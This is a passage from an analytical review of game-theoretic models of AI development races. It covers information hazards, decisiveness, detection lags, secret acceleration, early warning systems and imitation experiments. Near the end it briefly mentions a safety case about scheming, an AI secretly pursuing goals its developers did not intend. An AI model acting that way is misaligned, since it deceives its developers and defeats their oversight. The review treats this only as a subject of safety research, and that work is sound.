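| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

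Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then assumes it is as likely to win as any other. Since it has a fair chance of winning without being careless, it has something to lose by taking risks. They call the added danger when teams know more an *information hazard*, a harm that comes from people learning something true.

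A team that learns it is weak has less reason to be careful, because its safety matters only in the unlikely event that it wins. When two strong teams learn that they are equally capable, each has to cut its safety almost to nothing to get ahead of the other.

Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge when capability matters a lot (large µ), but public knowledge can be safer when both µ and enmity are low, as in the table's third row. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team wins only if every other team is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is reckless if the second team is close behind. In a two-team race with large µ, doubling µ cuts the risk to a quarter under private knowledge, but only halves it under public knowledge.

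The case in which no firm knows any firm's capability, including its own, is also the hardest to apply to companies. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading developers know a good deal about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the table's last two columns, where the answer depends on the parameter values.

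Adding teams always makes the race more dangerous if no team knows any team's capability, even its own, or if every team knows every team's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, adding teams can make the race safer because the winner is less likely to have low capability.

### The cliff in the payoffs

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, objects that such results depend on the highest score winning for certain. Under that assumption, either of two evenly matched teams can turn certain defeat into certain victory by being very slightly less careful than the other. Because even a tiny sacrifice of safety brings this large gain, each team keeps undercutting the other.

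In a real race, the more careful team might still win by luck. The post works out when a team gains from cutting safety if extra effort makes winning more likely but not certain. For two teams with equal safety and equal chances, a small cut benefits the team that makes it if the percentage fall in its safety is less than the enmity times the percentage rise in its chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.5, a team that made itself 5 percent less safe would have to raise its chance of winning by about 10 percent, from 50 to 55 percent, to be no worse off.

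The post also observes that not knowing a rival's capability has much the same effect as luck, because a team that doesn't know where its rival stands can't count on a small cut in safety to win. This gives a different reading of the information hazard, in which ignorance helps in the original model largely because nothing else makes the chance of winning change gradually as a team cuts safety. If luck already does this, secrecy helps less. One reader of the post concluded that a little more information is probably harmless, since nobody knows who will win and a developer that comes second can still earn a lot.

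### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues test this idea with a model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology. The states again trade safety against performance, which equals capability minus safety. A state ahead in performance by *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 each state is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of curve.

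The model is easiest to solve when the two states know they are equally capable. If one of them raises its safety by a small amount *x*, it benefits only if it wins, so its expected gain is *x*/2. But its chance of winning falls by *mx*/4, and losing instead of winning lowers its payoff by the enmity times the safety level *s*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* equals 2 divided by the product of *m* and the enmity. If this value exceeds 1, both states are fully safe.

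| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety of two level states, at an enmity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% |
| 6 | 65% | 37% |
| 30 | 95% | 7% |

Knowing that a rival is level is therefore harmless if luck matters enough, and very dangerous if it doesn't.

Making capabilities public can therefore lower or raise the risk. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher.

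As luck becomes more important, a state in a close race gains less from a small cut in safety, so races that everyone knows to be close quickly become safer. When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state still assumes that it is probably behind and keeps taking risks. In this model, such a race is never safer than one in which no state knows any capability, even its own.

In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that the model, unlike the older one, can explain why leading AI laboratories regularly published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety. Under the older model, knowing that they were close should have reduced their safety. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much those laboratories would have spent on safety if they had kept their results to themselves.

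### Missiles, satellites and the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building up its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of the race.

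The space race is their example of the opposite effect. Before October 1957, each side knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and did not prioritise speed. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public view. The United States hurried its own programme, failed in a test that December and launched its first satellite in January 1958.

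These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model. American leaders also had reasons for building missiles that had nothing to do with their estimate of the gap.

A known capability gap doesn't always lower the risk either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a state that is behind holds back until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by Stafford and co-authors finds that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

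Whether openness about AI capabilities is helpful or dangerous depends largely on the decisiveness of the race, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then sharply increased its spending on the bomb and gave less weight to safety. If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities would help early in the race and become dangerous near the end, when developers can see what it takes to win.

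That conclusion comes from a model in which each state chooses its safety level only once. If firms can respond to each other over time, openness has another advantage, because a firm that holds back can see whether its rival is doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that, for this reason, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

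### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the models so far, only the winner's safety matters, but a laboratory that comes second may also run dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels.

This creates a *moral hazard*, where a player takes less care because others bear part of the consequences. Suppose both states' safety counts equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows any capabilities. A state then gets half the benefit of its own care if it wins and almost none if it loses, because it hardly values a rival's safe victory. Its equilibrium safety is 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety counts, unless the incentive to be careful is strong enough to keep safety at its maximum.

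There is also an effect in the other direction when each state knows its own capability. Weak states take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose, but stronger states, which are more likely to win, take less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that overall risk rises. They suggest paying more attention to capable competitors in such a race, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

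### What the buyer gains and what everyone else loses

Emery-Xu and colleagues take the players' information as given. They suggest voluntary disclosure and spying on rivals as subjects for later work. A firm that can choose whether to monitor its rivals will decide based on its own gain, which may have little to do with the effect on safety.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) makes the general point that information can be valuable to one person but worthless to the community. In its example, people can only trade corn. Next year's harvest may be good or bad, and people can buy and sell claims that pay out in one case or the other. Somebody who secretly learned which it would be could sell the claims that were about to become worthless and buy more of the others. If everybody learned it, prices would adjust at once, and people would end up with the same corn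 as before. Any resources people spend on getting the information are therefore wasted for the community.

When people can also invest, public information has some value to the community because it directs investment to the right place, but the private reward for learning first is still too large. Hirshleifer distinguishes such foreknowledge, which everyone will eventually have, from discoveries that nobody would have unless somebody looked. Knowledge of a rival's capability is often closer to foreknowledge, since releasing the model usually reveals it.

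In an AI race, a firm learning its rival's capability can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose the two firms compete for a prize worth 100. The firm can be careful, which leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or hurry, which leaves a 40 percent chance. If the rival is far behind, the firm wins either way. If the rival is close, the firm wins half the time if it is careful and always if it hurries. The rival is always careful, and the firm cares only about winning without a disaster.

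The firm expects a payoff of 60 from hurrying, whether its rival is close or far behind. It expects 90 from being careful if the rival is far behind and 45 if the rival is close. A firm that looks will therefore be careful when its rival is far behind and hurry when the rival is close. A firm that doesn't look will be careful if it thinks the chance of a close rival is below two thirds, and hurry otherwise.

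| | 40% chance that the rival is close | 80% chance that the rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's choice without looking | Careful | Hurry |
| Firm's payoff without looking | 72 | 60 |
| Firm's payoff with a look, before its cost | 78 | 66 |
| Risk of disaster without looking | 10% | 40% |
| Risk of disaster with a look | 22% | 34% |

Learning the rival's capability is worth 6 to the firm whether the rival is probably far behind or probably close. When the rival is probably far behind, this knowledge more than doubles the risk of disaster, because a firm that would otherwise be careful learns when to hurry. It also reduces the rival's expected payoff from 18 to 0. When the rival is probably close, the race becomes safer because a firm that would otherwise hurry learns when it can slow down. The amount the firm would pay for the knowledge therefore doesn't indicate whether the race will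 become safer or more dangerous.

The example also leaves out the rival's response. If a close rival knew the firm had looked, it would expect to lose and might hurry too.

These results make it hard to say in general whether monitoring should be subsidised or taxed, because the answer depends on what firms would do if they knew nothing about each other's capability. Information about capability is most useful when developers are already racing because they fear a rival is close, and most dangerous when they are relaxed because they believe no rival is close.

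Theoretical results on compulsory disclosure are also mixed. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information sharing in contests*, study firms with private information about the value of winning. No firm wants to share on its own, whatever the others do. But if each firm's value of winning is independent of the others', they may all agree to share, and they then put less effort into the contest on average. If that effort is speed, an industry-wide agreement could slow an AI race. Denter and Sisak (2010), in *Where Ignorance is Bliss, ’tis Folly to be Wise*, find that when only one side's valuation is private, forcing that side to disclose it usually produces more wasteful competition than leaving the decision to the parties. Neither paper studies disclosure of capability or includes a disaster in its model.

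### Safety work as a view of capability

A firm that pays to see its rival's safety work may also learn, at no extra cost, how capable the rival is. If testers have spent a month checking whether a model can run a cyberattack by itself, a firm that reads their report will learn a good deal about what the model can do. The two kinds of information could affect safety in opposite directions. The firm might learn that its rival is careful, which in an assurance game is a reason to be careful too, but it might also learn that the rival is only weeks behind and so have a reason to hurry.

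This complicates the case for looking at a rival's safety results instead of its safety budget, because the results also reveal more about its capability.

Arms control has the same difficulty. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to show that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that the inspections would have provided both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

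Daley applies this to an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. To check that a run had stayed below the agreed limit, an inspector might need to know how many chips a data centre had, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. The same information would show how quickly the country could mobilise computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. A state that fears this will provide less data. Its rival will then be less certain that the state is complying and will ask for more access, which makes the fear worse.

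Daley expects the effect of disclosure to depend on how decisive the states think the race is, as it does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Warning each other about large training runs can reassure both sides if a small lead won't last, but the leader has no reason to take part if a small lead could bring lasting dominance.

Daley proposes *filterability*, which means designing the monitoring so that the inspector learns whether the other side is complying and as little else as possible, and so that the inspected side can check what the inspector collected. For two companies, an outside auditor might tell one whether its rival had finished its safety tests but not what the tests found. This would keep most information about the rival's capability private, but it would also reduce the information about safety to a yes or no. Even then, the timing of the tests could reveal when the rival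 planned to release its model. Daley considers some leakage unavoidable, and it is still a conjecture that a filter for computing data would work against a determined state.

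## Models in which a rival's actions are seen late, hidden or disclosed by choice

Information about a rival can be free and accurate but arrive too late to use. Three 2026 models address this and related problems. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm needs time to learn that its rival has stopped developing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, a firm can speed up in secret. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a laboratory may not believe its rival's warning of danger. None of the models includes a price for faster or clearer information, so the estimates below of what a firm would pay are inferred from the models' payoffs.

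### When each firm can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Better technology raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. The *hazard*, the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on the more advanced firm and falls to zero only once both have stopped.

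If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it believed its equally advanced rival would make no further progress. For that firm, which is as optimistic as possible about pulling ahead, another step would add more danger than profit. If either firm stops there, the other sees this and stops too. Both firms know this, so neither goes further. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

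In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If a technological lead of one unit gives a firm 73 percent of the market, they stop when the hazard is between 0.43 and 0.8. Competition can therefore more than double the hazard even when nothing is hidden.

### News that arrives late

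Suppose that when a firm stops racing, its rival finds out only after a random lag. The *detection rate*, written *ω*, is one divided by the average lag, so at a rate of 2 a year the news takes six months on average. The news is always true and, unlike a look that may find nothing, it always arrives unless disaster comes first. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

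This makes it risky to stop first, because while the rival continues, the firm that stopped loses business to it and remains exposed to the disaster.

Another of the paper's examples shows how much the lag matters. Its unit of time is unspecified and is assumed here to be a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 percent. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and a race lasts one year on average before disaster. Each firm's payoff is worth 1.18 years of its current profit if both race forever, and 10 years if both stop immediately.

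| Average lag | Payoff from stopping first | Payoff from stopping on news that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 10 years | 1.38 | 2.86 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 years | 8.90 | 9.53 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever only if the rival learns of the stop in less than 15 years on average. If the news takes longer, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, because neither gains by stopping alone. Both firms stopping at once also remains an equilibrium.

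The limit is as long as fifteen years, even though disaster would strike after one year on average, because mutual stopping is worth so much more than racing. At that lag, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster, but that is enough to make stopping worthwhile.

In general, a firm gains by stopping first if *ω* is greater than *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*). Here *r* is the discount rate, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *λ* is the hazard. A firm can therefore tolerate slower news when the technology is more dangerous. Doubling the hazard in the example raises the limit from 15 years to 35. A higher discount rate lowers the limit, to 3 years at 50 percent a year.

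With faster news, every equilibrium in the example ends the race in finite time, but the firms may still go past the point where they would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly. Each would rather stop second, because it earns more once its rival has stopped. They can end up in a *war of attrition*, where each side waits for the other to give in.

Fast news limits the wait because it reduces the advantage of stopping second. In the example, when the lag is short, that advantage over stopping first is about 7.5 times the average lag in years. Each firm loses about 7.5 for every year that both delay stopping, so it has little reason to hold out for much longer than the average lag. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that, when news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most of order 1/*ω*, so dividing a short lag by ten cuts that limit to roughly a tenth.

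How much a firm would pay for faster news depends on what it expects to happen. If the average lag fell from a year to six months, a firm that expected to stop first would gain 1.59 years of current profit, and a firm that expected to wait for its rival would gain 1.20 years. Two firms that expected to stop together would gain nothing. Two firms that expected to race forever would also gain nothing if the lag fell from 20 years to 16, because stopping first would still not be worthwhile.

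The firm that stops first benefits when its rival learns of the stop quickly, not when it learns about the rival more quickly itself. The firm would therefore pay to make itself easier to observe. Similarly, in the two-firm game where a firm can pay to look at its rival, the watched firm wants looking to be cheap enough that its rival will look.

### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

The results so far assume that each firm would stop if it expected the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the possibility that a rival will never stop. They call such a firm "crazy" and any other firm rational. An earlier version of the paper uses *trust* to mean a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

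The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. With the same numbers as before and an average lag of two years, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium if that probability is below about 9 percent. Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria for rational firms. Above about 17 percent, racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium, because a firm would gain by stopping first.

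This guarantee is weak just above the upper boundary. The probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the boundary odds of rationality to the actual odds. This limit is 100 percent at the boundary and about 4 percent if each firm thinks its rival is equally likely to be rational or crazy.

If two firms plan to stop racing at the same moment, each may be tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other stopped. Faster news of a rival's actions strengthens this temptation because confirmation takes less time. If one firm instead plans to stop first and let the other follow, faster news helps because a rational rival will follow sooner.

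The table shows both effects when each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational. Payoffs are again in years of current profit. The column for waiting gives the payoffs if a rational rival has already stopped, and the column for stopping first gives them if a rational rival will stop only once it hears the news.

| Average lag | Stop together | Keep racing until news of a stop | Stop first | Race forever |
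|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of four years, stopping together is an equilibrium because a firm does worse by waiting for confirmation. With a lag of one year, a firm does better by waiting, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so nobody stops. With a lag of six months, stopping first is better than racing, so one firm can stop first and the other can follow. Early stopping is possible when the average lag is above about 2.3 years or below about 0.56 years, but not in between.

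In this example, improving detection does limited harm. It can eliminate all stopping only if the firms' trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. At 8.3 percent trust, the chance that both firms are rational is less than 1 percent, and a single crazy firm makes disaster certain, so even a perfect agreement between rational firms would rarely prevent disaster.

The same effect can matter more with other numbers. Suppose the discount rate is 50 percent a year, the hazard is 0.6 and a rival's progress lowers profit at a rate of 40 percent a year. Faster news can then prevent any stopping if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between 63 and 70 percent. If they put that chance at two-thirds, the firms can stop together when the average lag is above 1.67 years, and one can lead the other when it is below 1.11 years. Between those values, they always race. The chance that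 both are rational is 44 percent, so a moderate improvement in monitoring could do serious damage.

A monitoring programme that improved gradually could therefore make matters worse before it made them better. This depends on the firms planning to stop at the same moment. If they had already agreed which would stop first, learning of each other's actions sooner would only help.

In the newsletter *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) took the paper's key conclusion to be that avoiding disaster depends on firms being able to trust each other. The payoffs support this, but they also suggest that a firm could buy some of that trust. At 8.3 percent trust and a one-year lag, a firm that could find out for certain whether its rival was rational would stop first if it was and race if it wasn't. This knowledge would be worth about 0.29 years of current profit.

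If the average lag instead fell to six months, a firm that moved first would gain only 0.02, while a firm that moved second would gain 0.57. A firm that expects to move first should therefore care more about what kind of company its rival is than about learning sooner what the rival has done. Evidence of this might include how the rival behaved the last time caution required a sacrifice.

### Speeding up in secret

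Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't restart after they stop, so news that a rival has stopped never goes out of date. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can change its speed at any time, so knowing that a rival held back yesterday is little help in judging what it is doing today. Each firm fears missing the news that the other has sped up.

The model adds a *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than the full development speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a shared hazard, which continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

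*Racing* means developing at full speed whatever happens. Under *pacing*, two firms level with the threshold advance together at the speed of safety research. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides how long to stay ahead before slowing down to let its rival draw level.

Suppose that the hazard is constant above the threshold. Again, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The paper's result then has three parts:

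| Hazard above the threshold | Racing is an equilibrium | Lasting pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No |
| Between the two boundaries | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

The lower boundary is the point where mutual racing and mutual pacing are equally profitable. Compared with pacing, racing together adds 1 − *g* to each firm's capability per unit of time, which raises profits at the rate (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A smaller hazard doesn't outweigh that gain.

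The upper boundary applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By pacing, the leader gives up profit growth at the rate (1 − *g*)*α*, but it avoids the hazard while its rival stays behind. If the hazard is greater than the lost growth, the leader prefers to pace, even if only until the rival catches up.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research advancing at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the model replaces it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In one example, this equivalent hazard is 0.9, and a small leader chooses between racing immediately and pacing until its rival catches up. The rival will race either way. The leader races because doing so immediately yields 0.3448 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3396 if it paces first.

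The rival in this example sees everything immediately, so the leader's restraint fails because of what the rival plans to do, not because the restraint is hidden. Seeing the leader's actions lets the rival respond but doesn't give it a reason to. Faster safety research, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

### How long a lead can stay hidden

The paper then separates internal capability from deployed capability. The rival sees a system only when its developer releases it, after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can therefore race for *L* before its rival notices, and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival may then race too, but it can't close the gap if both move at full speed.

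To sustain pacing, each firm paces until it sees any sign that its rival isn't, then races forever. Secretly speeding up is then worthwhile only if the profit from the hidden lead outweighs the later race and its dangers.

The condition for pacing compares two payoffs. *P*(0) is a firm's payoff from pacing forever, and *B*(*L*) is its payoff from racing while its rival paces for a period of *L* and then races too. At intermediate hazards, pacing is an equilibrium if *L* is no longer than *L*\*, the lag that solves

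*B*(*L*\*) = *P*(0).

The pacing payoff is *P*(0) = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the other payoff simplifies to

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − *e*^(−*aL*) × (1/*a* − 1/*b*),

where *a* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ* and *b* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*.

For example, with the earlier values of *α*, *β* and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.75, a firm gets 0.4 by pacing. Racing gives it 0.364 if its rival notices immediately and 0.444 if its rival never notices. The firm does equally well either way if its rival notices after a lag of 0.27.

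| Hazard | Average time to disaster above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.61 |

When the hazard is only slightly above the lower boundary, pacing is possible only if a rival's actions are seen almost immediately. At a hazard of 0.6, the lag can be no longer than about 5 percent of the average time to disaster, compared with 55 percent at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing is impossible at any lag when the hazard is below the lower boundary, and possible at any lag when it is at or above the upper boundary.

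A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium however quickly the firms see each other's internal systems. In this version of the game, that holds even when hazards are high.

At a hazard of 0.75, a firm's payoff rises from 0.364 to 0.4 if both firms switch from racing to pacing. If a lag of 0.4 currently prevents pacing, a firm should be willing to pay up to 10 percent of its value under racing to bring the lag below 0.27, provided that both firms would then pace. Cutting the lag from 0.6 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1 would be worth nothing, because neither cut crosses the 0.27 threshold.

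Paying to monitor a rival more closely may also be useless unless the firm lets the rival monitor it in return. A firm that can see its rival's actions quickly discourages the rival from speeding up in secret. But if the rival can't see the firm equally well, the firm still has its own reason to cheat, and the rival has no reason to trust it. In the paper, both firms see each other's actions after the same lag, so this goes beyond its results, but it follows from the same comparison of payoffs.

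*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. The paper's model may understate the problem this would address, because in it a system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. If a developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, a hidden lead is more valuable. If the system can cause a disaster before release, the danger also starts before any rival has seen it.

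Publishing research lets rivals use it as well as see it without delay. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. If they all published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a limit, because none of them could build a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can still get ahead even when its rivals see its actions immediately, so the threat of a race is needed to restrain it.

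### Warnings that fail to change anything

In both of these models, the firms know how dangerous the technology is. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, each of two laboratories has a private early warning system that produces evidence about the danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other.

The paper finds a *hysteresis trap*. Hysteresis means that a system's response depends on its past as well as on present conditions. The laboratories are so afraid of losing their position in the race that they set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to make them act together.

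Invented payoffs show how such a trap could work. Suppose carrying out a safety project lowers a laboratory's payoff by 2, and the danger is real with probability *q*. If the danger is real, each laboratory expects to lose 10 if neither acts, 6 if only one acts, and nothing if both act. A laboratory that acts alone also loses 1 to its rival by falling behind.

| | Rival acts | Rival doesn't act |
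|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | −3 − 6*q* |
| Don't act | 1 − 6*q* | −10*q* |

Both laboratories do better by acting together whenever *q* is above 20 percent. But a laboratory whose rival isn't acting will start a project only if *q* is above 75 percent. If both are already acting, each will continue as long as *q* is above 50 percent. A warning that raised *q* from 10 to 60 percent could therefore leave both racing, although two laboratories already cooperating would continue at that level of danger.

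In this example, better evidence about the danger wouldn't help unless it pushed *q* above 75 percent. At 60 percent, each laboratory needs confidence that the other will act, and news that its rival has started a project would provide it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about "warning shots", limited disasters that might persuade developers to take more care. In its winner-takes-all model, a warning shot does little to slow the race unless it changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. It can even speed up the race if a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because that developer becomes more afraid of letting the rival win.

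### Why a rival may not believe a warning

A laboratory that is behind gains if the leader slows down, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. The rival discounts the evidence because it suspects that some was withheld.

Suppose both laboratories initially put the danger at 20 percent, and a test gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. If one laboratory agrees in advance to report the result of a single test, and the result is alarming, the rival should raise its estimate to 59 percent. In the invented example, that estimate is high enough for each laboratory to act if it expects the other to.

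Suppose the laboratory runs five such tests with independent errors and reports one alarming result if it finds any. Even if there is no danger, it has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one alarming result. A rival that understands this should raise its estimate only to 31 percent, too low for it to act even if the other laboratory does. Selective reporting therefore makes the laboratory less persuasive even though it has more evidence. If all five results were alarming, it could have raised the rival's estimate above 99 percent by committing to publish everything.

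The paper also finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. One likely reason is that a false warning is then riskier for the sender. If a laboratory would gain 1 from a successful exaggeration and lose 3 if exposed, it has no reason to exaggerate once the chance of quick exposure exceeds 25 percent.

The rival most likely to believe a warning would soon have discovered the danger anyway, so the warning mainly saves it time. A rival far behind in its testing would learn more from the warning but has less reason to believe it. A laboratory might therefore pay to develop its own tests partly to make other laboratories' warnings more trustworthy, even if it seldom needed to run them.

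The paper also assesses how easily laboratories could manipulate current early warning systems. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The invented payoffs also give a rough idea of the value of seeing how a rival responds to its own warning. Suppose both laboratories initially put the chance that the danger is real at 20 percent, and one then learns for certain whether it is. If the danger is real, that laboratory will act even if it expects to act alone, because acting reduces its loss from 10 to 9.

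A rival that can see the project has good reason to believe that the danger is real, because a laboratory that knew there was no danger would lose 2 by carrying out the project just to make its rival follow. The rival therefore follows and loses 2 instead of 5, while the laboratory with the warning loses 2 instead of 9.

Before either laboratory knows whether the danger is real, a look at the other's safety work is worth 0.6 to the rival (20 percent of its gain of 3). Being seen is worth 1.4 to the laboratory that will get the warning (20 percent of its gain of 7), so that laboratory could pay the whole cost of a look that is too expensive for its rival. The look would have to show a genuine project, because a laboratory that could cheaply fake one would gain by tricking its rival into slowing down alone.

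## Race experiments in which players see each other's safety choices

Monitoring a rival is worth paying for only if the firm would act differently based on what it sees. The models so far assume that firms choose the most profitable response. In recent experiments, people and language models raced each other while able to see each other's safety choices, which gives some evidence of whether players respond at all.

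### Players that copy their rival

The experiments grew out of a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete over many rounds, and in each round, each one works either safely or unsafely. An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of safety work. The two share each round's revenue in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish gets a large prize. An unsafe developer risks a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and this risk grows with the share of rounds in which it was unsafe. Customers also have a fixed chance in each round of discovering unsafe work, in which case the developer loses that round's revenue.

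Some developers are always safe and others always unsafe. A third kind, called conditionally safe, starts safe and then copies its rival's previous choice, which it sees for free. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

In a short race, where the prize matters far more than revenue, copying a rival's safety choices achieves nothing. A conditionally safe developer sees its rival's first unsafe move only after the rival has taken the lead, and matching the rival's speed from then on doesn't close the gap. If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, developers as a group do better by being safe once the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, but safe strategies spread only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). For *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more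 likely to include an unsafe developer who wins.

Copying a rival's safety choices can sustain safety in a long race, where revenue matters more than the prize. Suppose safety costs 1 a round, the market is worth 4 and customers never find out about unsafe work. By Han and colleagues' formulas, always-safe developers hold out against unsafe ones only if the setback risk exceeds 64 percent, while for conditionally safe developers it need only exceed 25 percent. Part of this difference comes from the generous assumption that a conditionally safe developer faces no setback risk even while it copies an unsafe rival. If it faced the same risk as the rival, its threshold would be 50 percent.

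Copying an unsafe rival loses its advantage if customers often find out about unsafe work. A developer that stays safe gets the whole market whenever customers reject the rival's product, and it gives up this gain if it copies the rival.

A fee for looking would weaken the conditional strategy. A fee of 0.2 a round would raise the threshold from 25 to 35 percent. A developer that was always safe and never looked would also earn more than one that paid to look, so looking would tend to die out among safe developers and leave them open to an unsafe newcomer. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) finds a similar effect in simpler games, where a monitoring cost sharply reduced the share of players who copied their partner's last move. The drop was largest in stag hunts, where copying nearly vanished in many cases. Cooperation in those games held up fairly well because it came mostly from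 players who cooperated without looking. The monitoring cost reduced cooperation more in prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation depended on the copiers.

### A race between pairs of people

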